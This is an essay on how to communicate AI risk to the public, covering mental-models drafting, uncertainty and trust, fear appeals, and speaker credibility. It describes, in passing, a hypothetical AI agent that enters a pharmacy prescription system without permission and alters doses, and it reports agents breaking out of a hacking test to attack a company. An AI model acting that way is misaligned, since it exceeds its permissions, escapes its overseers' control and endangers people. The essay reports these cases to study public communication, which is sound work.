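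Researchers on risk communication have a method that includes both checks. Its aim also suits a regulator better than FrameWorks' does, because FrameWorks wants people to see AI as a matter of justice and to support regulation. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, defines risk communication as an exchange of information that helps people make good decisions about a possible harm. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. When researchers asked people about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, many assumed it would contaminate a home for years, like toxic waste. A leaflet about radon's dangers would have frightened these people without telling them the most useful thing they didn't know, which is that a radon problem is easy to fix.

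Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, advise telling people what they need to know and don't already know. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent maintains the software of a pharmacy chain. One weekend it gets into the prescription system without permission and changes the dose on some repeat prescriptions before staff shut it down. The regulator has to publish a notice, and its staff apply this advice in five steps.

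1. They find out what people have to decide and which facts bear on it. Customers mostly want to know whether the pills in their cupboard are safe, so the regulator brings in pharmacists as well as software engineers.

2. They draw what the experts know as an influence diagram, in which an arrow joins two facts if knowing one helps to predict the other. The day someone collected a prescription affects the chance that the dose is wrong, and the type of drug affects how much harm a wrong dose would do.

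3. They interview customers, starting with open questions such as "What do you think happened?" Some blame a hacker. Others think the agent is still changing prescriptions. One man has stopped taking his heart tablets altogether.

4. They compare the customers' picture with the experts'. The notice will have to correct the beliefs about hackers and continuing changes. The heart tablets reveal a gap in the experts' diagram, because none of the experts had thought about people giving up medicine that was perfectly all right. A questionnaire can then show how common each belief is.

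5. They write a draft, ask people to say whatever comes into their heads as they read it, and revise it until the misunderstandings stop.

The first draft might look like this.

> An AI agent changed the dose on some repeat prescriptions at Northgate Pharmacies between Friday and Monday. If you collected medicine on those days, compare the label with your last one. If the dose is different, call your pharmacist before you take any more. If the dose is the same, keep taking the medicine. We have found 340 changed prescriptions. Staff are still checking two of the nine regions, and we expect the total to be between 340 and 600. The agent can no longer reach the prescription system. We do not yet know why it made the changes. We will publish our next findings on 20 March.

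A woman reading this aloud might stop at "AI agent" and ask whether he has lost his job. The regulator could replace the phrase with "a computer program that was maintaining the chain's software with nobody checking each step". Defining AI as pattern-finding would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about their pills.

Staff should then test whether readers understand the notice by asking questions that have right answers, such as what someone should do if they collected tablets on Saturday and the dose is different, or whether the program could still be changing prescriptions. Staff could also ask whether the regulator is handling the incident well, but favorable answers may only mean that the notice sounds calm.

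Limited evidence suggests that the method works better than ordinary drafting. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in February 2014, found more than 100 papers that applied the method. Only 12 of them compared the resulting message with a control, and only five of those reported assigning people at random. All 12 found a benefit on at least one outcome, most often knowledge, but a study that measures several outcomes is more likely to find a benefit on one of them by chance. Only four of the 12 tested the message on the people it was meant for. At least one of the method's inventors worked on each of the seven American studies.

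The method is also easier to use when people have something to decide. A customer can check a label, but it is much less clear what a member of the public should do about the risk of extinction, apart from voting or contacting a representative. What people need to know to do that depends on which policies are under discussion. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts the method to public decisions about emerging technologies. For AI, such decisions would include whether to license agents. The regulator would then have to explain the arguments for and against licensing, and people on both sides would object to some of its omissions.

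### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The draft notice admits twice that the regulator doesn't know something. Officials often worry that such admissions make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this concern with 4,249 people. Some read only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

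The table shows the combined effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| How people learned of the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03* |
| Sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Expressing uncertainty as a range reduced trust very little, while expressing it in a vague sentence reduced trust more. When the number was about migration, people who liked immigration and people who didn't reacted the same way. The researchers then tested a range in a real article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the unemployment figure and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*,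 a later study in several countries, also found that expressing uncertainty in a sentence slightly reduced trust in the source, while using a range did not.

Adding the word "estimated" didn't affect trust, but it also didn't make people think the number was less certain. A regulator that writes "an estimated 340 prescriptions" may think it has been open about the uncertainty when most readers haven't noticed it.

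Communicators who overstate their certainty can lose more trust when the evidence changes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The other half heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the representative equally until they learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident version. The confident representative had also promised that restrictions would end, while the other said only that they might, so the promise may explain part of the difference. The lesson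 still applies to incident notices, because the first count of affected people is often wrong.

These results may not carry over to the largest AI risks. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) distinguishes margins of error from gaps in knowledge and from disagreement among experts. Margins of error do little harm to trust, and admitting a gap often does none, although a study in Spain found that people trusted the health ministry less when its director was uncertain about a flu outbreak. People tend to react badly to disagreement among experts, and most of the uncertainty about extinction from AI is of this kind. Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from a sample, but a regulator has no such sample for extinction from AI, and a range based on experts' differing guesses would look more precise than it is.

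The regulator might do better to describe what experts agree they don't know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that sources are less credible when half the experts claim a danger exists and half deny it than when all agree that the matter is uncertain. But the regulator could honestly claim such agreement about AI only if researchers did agree, and some are very confident in one direction or the other. Gretton and Mastroianni also describe a Canadian study of an invented microbe in tap water, in which people trusted the government slightly more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions. For AI, a regulator could say that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and then list what it requires companies to do in the meantime.

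### What public bodies do in practice

The British government runs a regular survey of public attitudes to data and AI. It can show whether a belief is common or spreading, but its fixed questions can't uncover a misunderstanthat nobody thought to ask about. British public bodies also hold public dialogues, in which a small group of people hears from specialists over several sessions and discusses what should happen. These dialogues are better at revealing unexpected misunderstandings. But by the end, the participants know much more than most of the public, so officials still need to test a notice on people who are new to the subject.

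The US Food and Drug Administration built more of what the mental-models method requires. According to Issues in Science and Technology, it began in 2003 and later created a strategic plan, a practical guide and an advisory committee of researchers and practitioners. It then disbanded the social science staff who supported this work, and as of early 2023 the committee had not met since 2018. If an AI regulator waited for a serious incident before hiring social scientists, it would have to write its first notice about the incident without them.

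Regulators also have to decide how much to say when people worry about a risk that experts consider small. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report on food safety in the European Union, describes a conflict between avoiding overreaction and giving people information to build trust. Saying little may keep people calm at first, but they may become alarmed if a journalist later publishes what the regulator left out.

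Many official texts are meant only to persuade. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, Britain's National Health Service encouraged people to get vaccinated and described the vaccines as safe and effective, but said little about side effects or uncertainty.

### Where informing ends and persuading begins

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared a text based on that one with a more balanced version. The balanced version followed five rules: inform instead of persuading, give the costs as well as the benefits in line with the weight of evidence, disclose uncertainty, say how good the evidence is, and correct misinformation in advance. About 2,000 British adults who had not yet been vaccinated each read one of the two. On average, the two groups trusted what they read equally and were equally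 willing to have the vaccine. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more and felt less angry about it.

In a second experiment, about a new nuclear power station, people trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more. A public body that tested the texts only for their effect on support would have chosen the one that people trusted less.

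A campaign can reasonably make that choice. Viewers can usually tell that it wants something, and its opponents can run their own advertisements. But a regulator spends money from people on both sides, and many readers have nowhere else to learn what happened. It may also gain from the result. If it tested notices until it found the one that most increased support for licensing AI agents, then told lawmakers that the public wants licensing, it would be using opinions it had helped create as evidence for giving itself more power. It also can't use claims that meet only the campaigners' looser standards of evidence, such as the 75% job losses in Blue Rose's video, however well those claims test.

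Regulators are still justified in persuading people to do some things. If one notice gets more customers to check their labels than another, the regulator should use the more effective one, because nearly everyone who understood the danger would want to check. Persuasion is harder to justify when people could understand all the facts and still disagree, as they do about licensing agents or pausing AI development.

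Critics of this distinction point out that every wording is a choice. The pharmacy notice could call what happened an error, an attack or an incident. It could report the 340 prescriptions that changed or the much larger number that didn't, and it could name or omit the company that built the agent. Each version is accurate, but each might lead readers to a different view of AI. Kerr and colleagues had the same difficulty, since they had to judge which facts and uncertainties to put in the balanced text.

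The objection is right that no notice is perfectly neutral, but a regulator can make its choices harder to abuse. Before any incident, it can decide which facts every notice must contain and ask both the developer and its critics to mark the sentences they consider unfair. It can also run a survey experiment to see whether a notice changes opinions about licensing, in order to detect persuasion, not increase it. If support for licensing rises when the notice says "attack" but not when it says "incident", the wording is causing the change and the regulator should look for a plainer word. If support rises equally with either word, the facts are probably changing people's minds, and there is nothing to correct.

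## Whether frightening messages work

People who object to the extinction script usually say either that it will alarm viewers so much that they forget about lost jobs and biased software, or that viewers will find it too frightening to think about and will look away. Both are unlikely to be true of the same viewer. Psychologists have studied frightening messages about smoking, driving and disease for decades, and a few researchers have now tested such messages about AI.

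### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords likewise said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

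The complaint could mean that individuals who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, or that newspapers, funders and governments neglect those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individuals in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

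In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

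Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
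| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rating rose by 0.28, which is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Ratings of six of the seven immediate harms also rose, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

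The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. It would have been clearly significant if Hoes and Gilardi had tested nothing else, but they preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after correction for multiple tests it narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051). When they asked the same question in Study 3, they found a small rise instead. The P-value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so that study could easily have missed a fall of 0.1 but probably not one of 0.4. There might be a real effect on some people or some harms, since half the people in Study 2 were British and each person rated only one immediate harm, but chance is the simpler explanation.

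Another strange result is that people rated existential risks as having about as much impact as immediate ones, if they happened. Taken literally, this means they thought the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software. Perhaps people who doubted that a catastrophe would happen also gave it a low score for impact, in which case the ratings don't separate likelihood from impact as well as Hoes and Gilardi intended.

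A bigger limitation is that people can rate one risk as more worrying without rating another as less worrying. Someone can give both extinction and bias an 8, but a newspaper's only technology reporter can't cover both on the same day, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

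An experiment in which people read five headlines in a few minutes can't show how years of coverage affect newspapers, grants or laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

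That argument needs evidence of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and finds gaps between them. For example, critics say that talk of extinction drew hype and investment to AI, but ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment. Even if the talk attracted money, that money didn't necessarily reduce work on present harms. According to the paper, a warning could still distract people if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms.

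Researchers could test whether the extinction statement of May 2023 distracted institutions from bias and fraud by counting news articles, parliamentary hearings and grants on those subjects before and after it. They would need a comparison with subjects the statement couldn't have affected, and the AI boom that followed ChatGPT would still make the result hard to interpret.

The experiments remove one reason for the advertising group to reject the extinction script, because viewers will probably care about jobs as much after seeing it as they did before. But the group can afford only one advertisement. If it chooses extinction, nobody will see its jobs script, which is a small-scale case of the institutional kind of distraction.

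### Why a threat needs a remedy

In the extended parallel process model, the most common theory of frightening messages, people first judge the threat and then judge whether they can do anything about it. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the model, people who see a serious threat and a good remedy will try to control the danger, while people who see a serious threat and no remedy will instead try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

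Efficacy, the belief that there is a remedy, has two parts. Self-efficacy is the belief that you can do what the message asks, and response efficacy is the belief that doing it would help. Suppose an advertisement ends after a scientist says that AI could kill everyone within ten years. The easiest way for a viewer to feel better is to decide that the scientist is a crank. If the advertisement adds that Congress will vote next month on mandatory testing and gives a number to call, the viewer can call instead. She probably believes that she can make a phone call, but she may not believe that it will change a vote or that the law will stop a dangerous system.

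*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and other theories by combining results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, so a typical person who received the message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could act, or that acting would work. These messages had an average effect of about 0.43, compared with about 0.21 for messages without such statements. The messages without them still worked, which contradicted the stricter version of the theory, that fear without a remedy backfires. These averages come from different studies, so other differences between the messages may explain part of the gap.

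Some of the other results would also be useful to a scriptwriter:

- Messages worked better when they asked for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for a lasting habit. "Call before the vote" is a better request on this evidence than "follow AI policy".

- Making a message more than moderately frightening made no clear difference (−0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Only 21 samples allowed this comparison, so extra fear could still help or hurt somewhat, but there is little reason to add scenes of dying children.

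- Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed people's own risk did affect behaviour. A script about the end of humanity easily covers how bad it would be. It may do less to make a viewer feel that this could happen to her.

Some psychologists dispute the evidence that frightening messages work. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, accept only experiments that randomly vary both threat and efficacy and then measure behaviour, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't support fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, reply that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

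Neither side is neutral, since Albarracín also worked on the 248-sample analysis and three of Kok's group (Peters, Ruiter and Kok) had earlier written a critical one, *Threatening communication*. That analysis used the strict criteria and found only six studies that met them. The choice is therefore between a large body of evidence that is partly about opinions and intentions, and a very small one about behaviour.

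The same gap appears in research on vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening message and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

Both camps accept that efficacy matters, but it is unusually hard to provide in messages about AI risks. A smoker can quit, whereas no individual can protect herself from a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI system. She needs a government to act, and she has to trust that it will.

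### Fear, hope and support for a pause

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI for her dissertation, which she described on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

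The fear article raised people's estimates of existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of people who read the fear article chose the highest level of risk, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest level was a third as large as in the control group. But readers found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect.

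Fear also did most to increase support for a six-month pause on some AI development. People who felt afraid while reading were more likely to support the pause, and those who felt hopeful were less likely to.

By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The data therefore don't support the claim, made in an automated summary on the forum, that hope creates more support than fear. With about 300 people in each group, Johanna could expect to detect only differences of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so hope may have a small advantage that her study missed.

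Her more useful finding is that the hope article seemed to do well because its readers were more likely to think regulation would work. That belief seemed to matter more for supporting regulation than fear did, though fear still helped. This fits the theory, since people who read about progress in reducing a danger also learn that somebody can reduce it. Support for a pause may depend less on such beliefs, because anyone can see how stopping something might make it safer.

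Johanna assigned the articles at random but relied on people's own reports of how they had felt, and someone who already wanted a pause may have reported more fear for that reason. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that she used only one article per emotion, so something else about the articles might have caused the differences. Johanna wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

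Her study also measured whether people intended to read more about AI risk or talk to someone about it in the next six months. Both the fear article and the hope article increased those intentions slightly, which suggests that fear did not make people want to avoid the subject. Nobody checked whether the conversations happened.

### Stories about one victim

A message can also be alarming because it is easy to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2023 honours-thesis study of this, led by Tabi Ward. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics about the problem. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI before and after reading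 one version.

Concern rose after every story, and rose slightly more when the story was about one person (a statistically significant coefficient of 0.06). Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and this accounted for most of the difference. (A chart caption in the write-up says the statistical versions were more vivid, presumably by mistake.) Whether the risk felt controllable made no noticeable difference.

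The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only invented one. The others came from news reports. So a story apparently doesn't have to be true to alarm people, as long as they can picture it. The extinction script may therefore work even though it has no real victims to show. The scientist could describe one nurse's last shift in a hospital where the systems have stopped obeying the staff, rather than eight billion deaths.

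A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also learn something true. A reader might finish the nerve agent story very worried about chemical weapons but knowing nothing about AI systems that escape human control, and she would then support different laws. The scientist's story about the nurse would have to show how the systems got out of control, or viewers might think it was about faulty hospital equipment.

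### Whether reminders of death make people defensive

Trippenbach and colleagues expect warnings of extinction to fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data are relevant because 89 of their 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for three predictions that terror management theory makes about frightening messages. The theory says that people first push the thought of death away and later comfort themselves by protecting their self-esteem. It therefore predicts that messages mentioning death should work better after a delay than immediately. It also predicts that mentioning death should help a message that asks for something good for self-esteem, such as dieting to look better, and weaken one that asks people to give up something that makes them feel attractive, such as tanning.

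This counts against the theory as a reason to avoid the extinction script. So do Johanna's study and the small pilot and event surveys, none of which found that a warning about AI catastrophe clearly backfired. But most of the messages in the big analysis were about a person's own death from something like smoking. The death of everyone may feel different, and it isn't obvious whether that would make a message more or less effective.

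The other weakness is that the experiment asks everyone to watch to the end, while people at home can change the channel. If a frightening message makes them do so in the first few seconds, the experiment will miss it. A simple test would add a skip button to the jobs video and the extinction video and record who presses it and when.

For now, disbelief looks like a bigger obstacle than terror. Readers trusted Johanna's fear article less than the others, and the first audiences for Engagious' script found its catastrophes implausible.

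### Whether a real incident makes catastrophe believable

Engagious's report on its focus groups is the best evidence so far on this point, but it is thin. The incident was the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability (Amanpour and Company, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, 2026).

The script for the first round of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July, used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as its evidence for catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the Hugging Face story, and participants began to take the later warnings seriously.

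Engagious recommends the following order for a message:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face attack, as a sign of problems that are starting to appear.
3. Future dangers, beginning with people who use AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain power over others, and ending with AI that threatens people by itself.
4. Specific things the government should do.

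The order fits the other research. Worry about jobs and worry about extinction don't seem to compete, so a script can raise both. The third step starts with human misuse of AI, which worries more Americans than AI acting alone does. The last step offers a remedy, and the groups' reactions show that it has to address several doubts. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

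These are all doubts about response efficacy. The participants had accepted the danger but weren't sure the remedy would work. A script could address these doubts by specifying who would run the tests and what would happen to a company that failed one.

It is much less certain that the incident itself made the difference, because other things changed between rounds. The rewrite that added Hugging Face also removed the company chiefs, so conservatives may have responded better because they no longer heard from Altman. The new argument about dehumanisation scored much better than the one it replaced, and the line about science fiction may have made the speaker seem more reasonable. The people who revised the script also knew what had gone wrong with the first version, so the second was likely to do better anyway.

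The news had also changed between the rounds. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* shows that OpenAI's part in it was public by the end of that month. The story was out before the first round, but two more weeks of coverage followed before the second. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack by name, but they might still have got the general impression that AI was getting out of control.

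The groups were also small, and Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. Its short summary omits the number of participants and the dial scores, so readers can't tell what "sizable" means.

Communicators also risk telling the story badly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Amanpour and Company that headlines about machines going rogue were the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Critics first made this complaint about hypothetical future systems, and it is now being made about a real attack.

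A careful script would say that OpenAI had set out to test how well its agents could hack. A viewer who heard only that AI agents attacked a company might think they had suddenly turned from routine work, such as answering emails, to hacking. If she later learned about the test, she might feel tricked, and people who favour plain speaking see this danger in hiding things from an audience. The accurate version is still alarming, because the agents were supposed to stay inside the test, and it makes clear that a company was responsible for keeping them there.

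The attack shows that a company lost control of its agents once. It can't prove that AI will cause extinction, and someone could reasonably conclude that companies will learn from it. But it is a counterexample to the belief that AI systems never do anything their makers didn't intend, which may be why the rest of the script became easier to believe.

### An experiment on the incident

To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would change only the middle of the script. Each video would have the same speaker, opening about present harms, line about science fiction and proposals.

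One version of the middle would report the Hugging Face attack as news. Another would describe the same events as something that could happen, starting with "Imagine that". The third would spend the same time explaining how companies test AI. The news and imagined versions would be equally vivid, so any difference in their effects would show how much it matters that the attack really happened. Comparing the imagined version with the third would show the effect of a good story by itself.

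Researchers would make each of the three versions with and without the warnings from company chiefs, and add a seventh video on an unrelated subject. Comparing the results would show whether the second Engagious script improved because it added the attack or because it removed the chiefs' warnings.

Many more people have heard of the attack since August, and they would recognise the imagined version. Researchers could ask participants at the start whether they had heard of the attack, among other recent news stories, and analyse separately the answers of those who hadn't. They would tell everyone the facts at the end.

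If about half the viewers of one version thought a catastrophe plausible, detecting a five-point difference from another version would require about 1,560 people per version, or 780 per video. Engagious found that liberals and conservatives reacted differently, so the experiment would need that many of each, or about 9,400 people in total, not counting the control group. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues reported, that would cost about $23,000. The experiment could show whether the incident persuades conservatives. It could show that the incident persuades conservatives more than liberals only if the two effects differed by about seven points or more.

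Participants in the first round supported the proposals without believing in catastrophe, so asking about support alone wouldn't be enough. The researchers should also offer everyone the chance to message their representative, and question the participants again two weeks later.

Another video could skip the opening about jobs and children and start with the attack. Engagious assumed that a script must first win people's trust by talking about present harms, and both of its rounds opened that way. The full sequence is too long to fit in thirty seconds. If the shorter version worked equally well, the advertising group could start with Hugging Face and use the time saved to say what the government should require.

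## Which speakers people believe about AI

The advertising group still has to decide who reads its script. The scientist and the company chief both claim to know about AI, and an AI company's employee or a government official could too. To compare them, the group needs to know whom people say they trust, whose name changes what people think of a message, and whom people will actually hear. These answers may differ. A viewer might tell a pollster that she trusts university researchers most, react to a warning the same way whether it comes from a researcher or a reporter, and get most of her AI news from clips of Sam Altman.

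### Whom people say they trust

Three American surveys from 2025 covered different questions, though all seem to show that people trust experts. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports who people think gives good guidance on AI safety. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (Fathom, 2025) reports who they think should set limits on AI. *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) covers attitudes toward scientists in general.

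| | Future of Life Institute | Fathom | University of Wisconsin (Mackey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whom would you trust most for guidance on AI safety? | How much do you trust each of these to ensure that AI has proper guardrails? | Do scientists act in the best interests of the public? |
| Sample | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October | 2,036 people, 28 August to 4 September | 7,066 adults, September and October |
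| Sponsor | A nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause | A group that promotes independent checks on AI | A research institute and a foundation |
| Result | 69% named AI researchers or international bodies | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal agencies 42%, elected officials in Washington 35% | 51% agreed |

The 69% combines university researchers, nonprofit researchers and international bodies, so it can't show how many people trust university researchers in particular. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, lists university researchers first among the trusted sources. But respondents had read a description of superhuman AI that included what many AI researchers believe about it. If the questions came in the same order as the report, the survey had presented AI researchers as authorities before asking whom people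 trusted.

Fathom described its experts as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", and few people would object to someone described that way. The result also supports Fathom's own proposal for independent bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom's summary reports the 35% as trust in the federal government, but the detailed results show that it applies only to elected officials in Washington.

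Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of speaker. Half the public trusted technology companies in Fathom's survey, but 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The poll's sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favours a cautious approach to AI. Opinion may have changed in two years, but "executives" is also a less appealing word than "companies". Similarly, 68% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that they "trust science and scientists" in Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026), while only 51% in the Wisconsin survey thought scientists act in the public's interest. Someone who thinks scientists are competent but mainly serve their own careers could agree with the first statement and reject the second.

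Most of these questions are also about who should have power over AI, and the advertising group isn't giving its speakers any. A viewer can oppose letting a company chief write the rules for AI and still believe him when he says AI is dangerous.

One in five people in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI and 30% among those very concerned about its long-term impact. So the people most concerned about AI are among the hardest for any expert to reach.

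### Officials and politicians

People trust officials less than independent experts, and how much they trust officials probably depends partly on who is president. In Fathom's survey, conducted under a Republican president, 50% of Republicans trusted federal agencies on AI, compared with 40% of Democrats and 33% of independents. The order might reverse under a Democratic president. But trust in the government on AI was low before the current administration too. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that 26% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government, compared with 41% for technology companies.

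Trust has also fallen further on other subjects. Fewer than half of Americans trust information from government agencies (AP-NORC, *State of the Facts 2026*). President Trump would be a particularly risky speaker, since 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

An agency might do better to send one of its career scientists to speak than its leader. In a February survey of 1,650 adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found significantly more confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. A career scientist can say that she held the same job under the last president. An AI regulator could similarly have the engineer who investigated an incident explain it to the public, although these surveys don't appear to have tested this for AI.

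### Expertise, honesty and shared identity

People usually judge a speaker's credibility by whether he is in a position to know (expertise) and whether he would tell them what he knows (perceived honesty). They usually also consider whether he seems to be on their side, with similar values and a similar idea of what would be a bad outcome (shared identity).

The company chief in the example has plenty of expertise, but viewers may doubt his honesty. The scientist may be honest and expert but seem to belong to the other political party. Respondents in Walter and colleagues' surveys rated AI scientists fairly high on competence but low on trustworthiness and shared values. Listing more qualifications for such a speaker would strengthen their perceived competence, which is already the strongest part of their credibility.

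Party most affects how people respond to a speaker's identity. In the Wisconsin survey, 68% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans agreed that scientists act in the public's best interests. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that recent trends reflect a long-term split between the parties more than a general loss of confidence. Yet the parties hardly differ on AI's risk to society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought it was very or extremely high. Many Republicans therefore share scientists' worry about AI but don't trust scientists to act in the public's best interests.

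The advertisement might divide viewers less if its caption called the speaker an "AI researcher" rather than a "scientist", because Walter and colleagues found that ideology had little to do with people's views of AI scientists. But that caption might also make viewers wonder whether she builds the systems she is warning about.

Expertise is also harder to establish when experts disagree. *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, who were divided on AI's effects on society. Only 3% named existential risk as their single greatest worry. The survey took place in summer 2024, before reasoning models were released, and someone can take a danger seriously without it being their greatest worry. Still, an opponent of the extinction script could easily find a scientist to dispute it.

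#### Why speaking against one's own interest can help

Listeners who can't check a claim often ask why the speaker is making it. They learn little from the claim if he would gain from making it whether or not it was true, but they have more reason to think he believes it if making it harms his own interests.

In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests, using arguments about how much power prosecutors should have. A convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker prosecutors, which would benefit him, but a lot when he argued for stronger ones.

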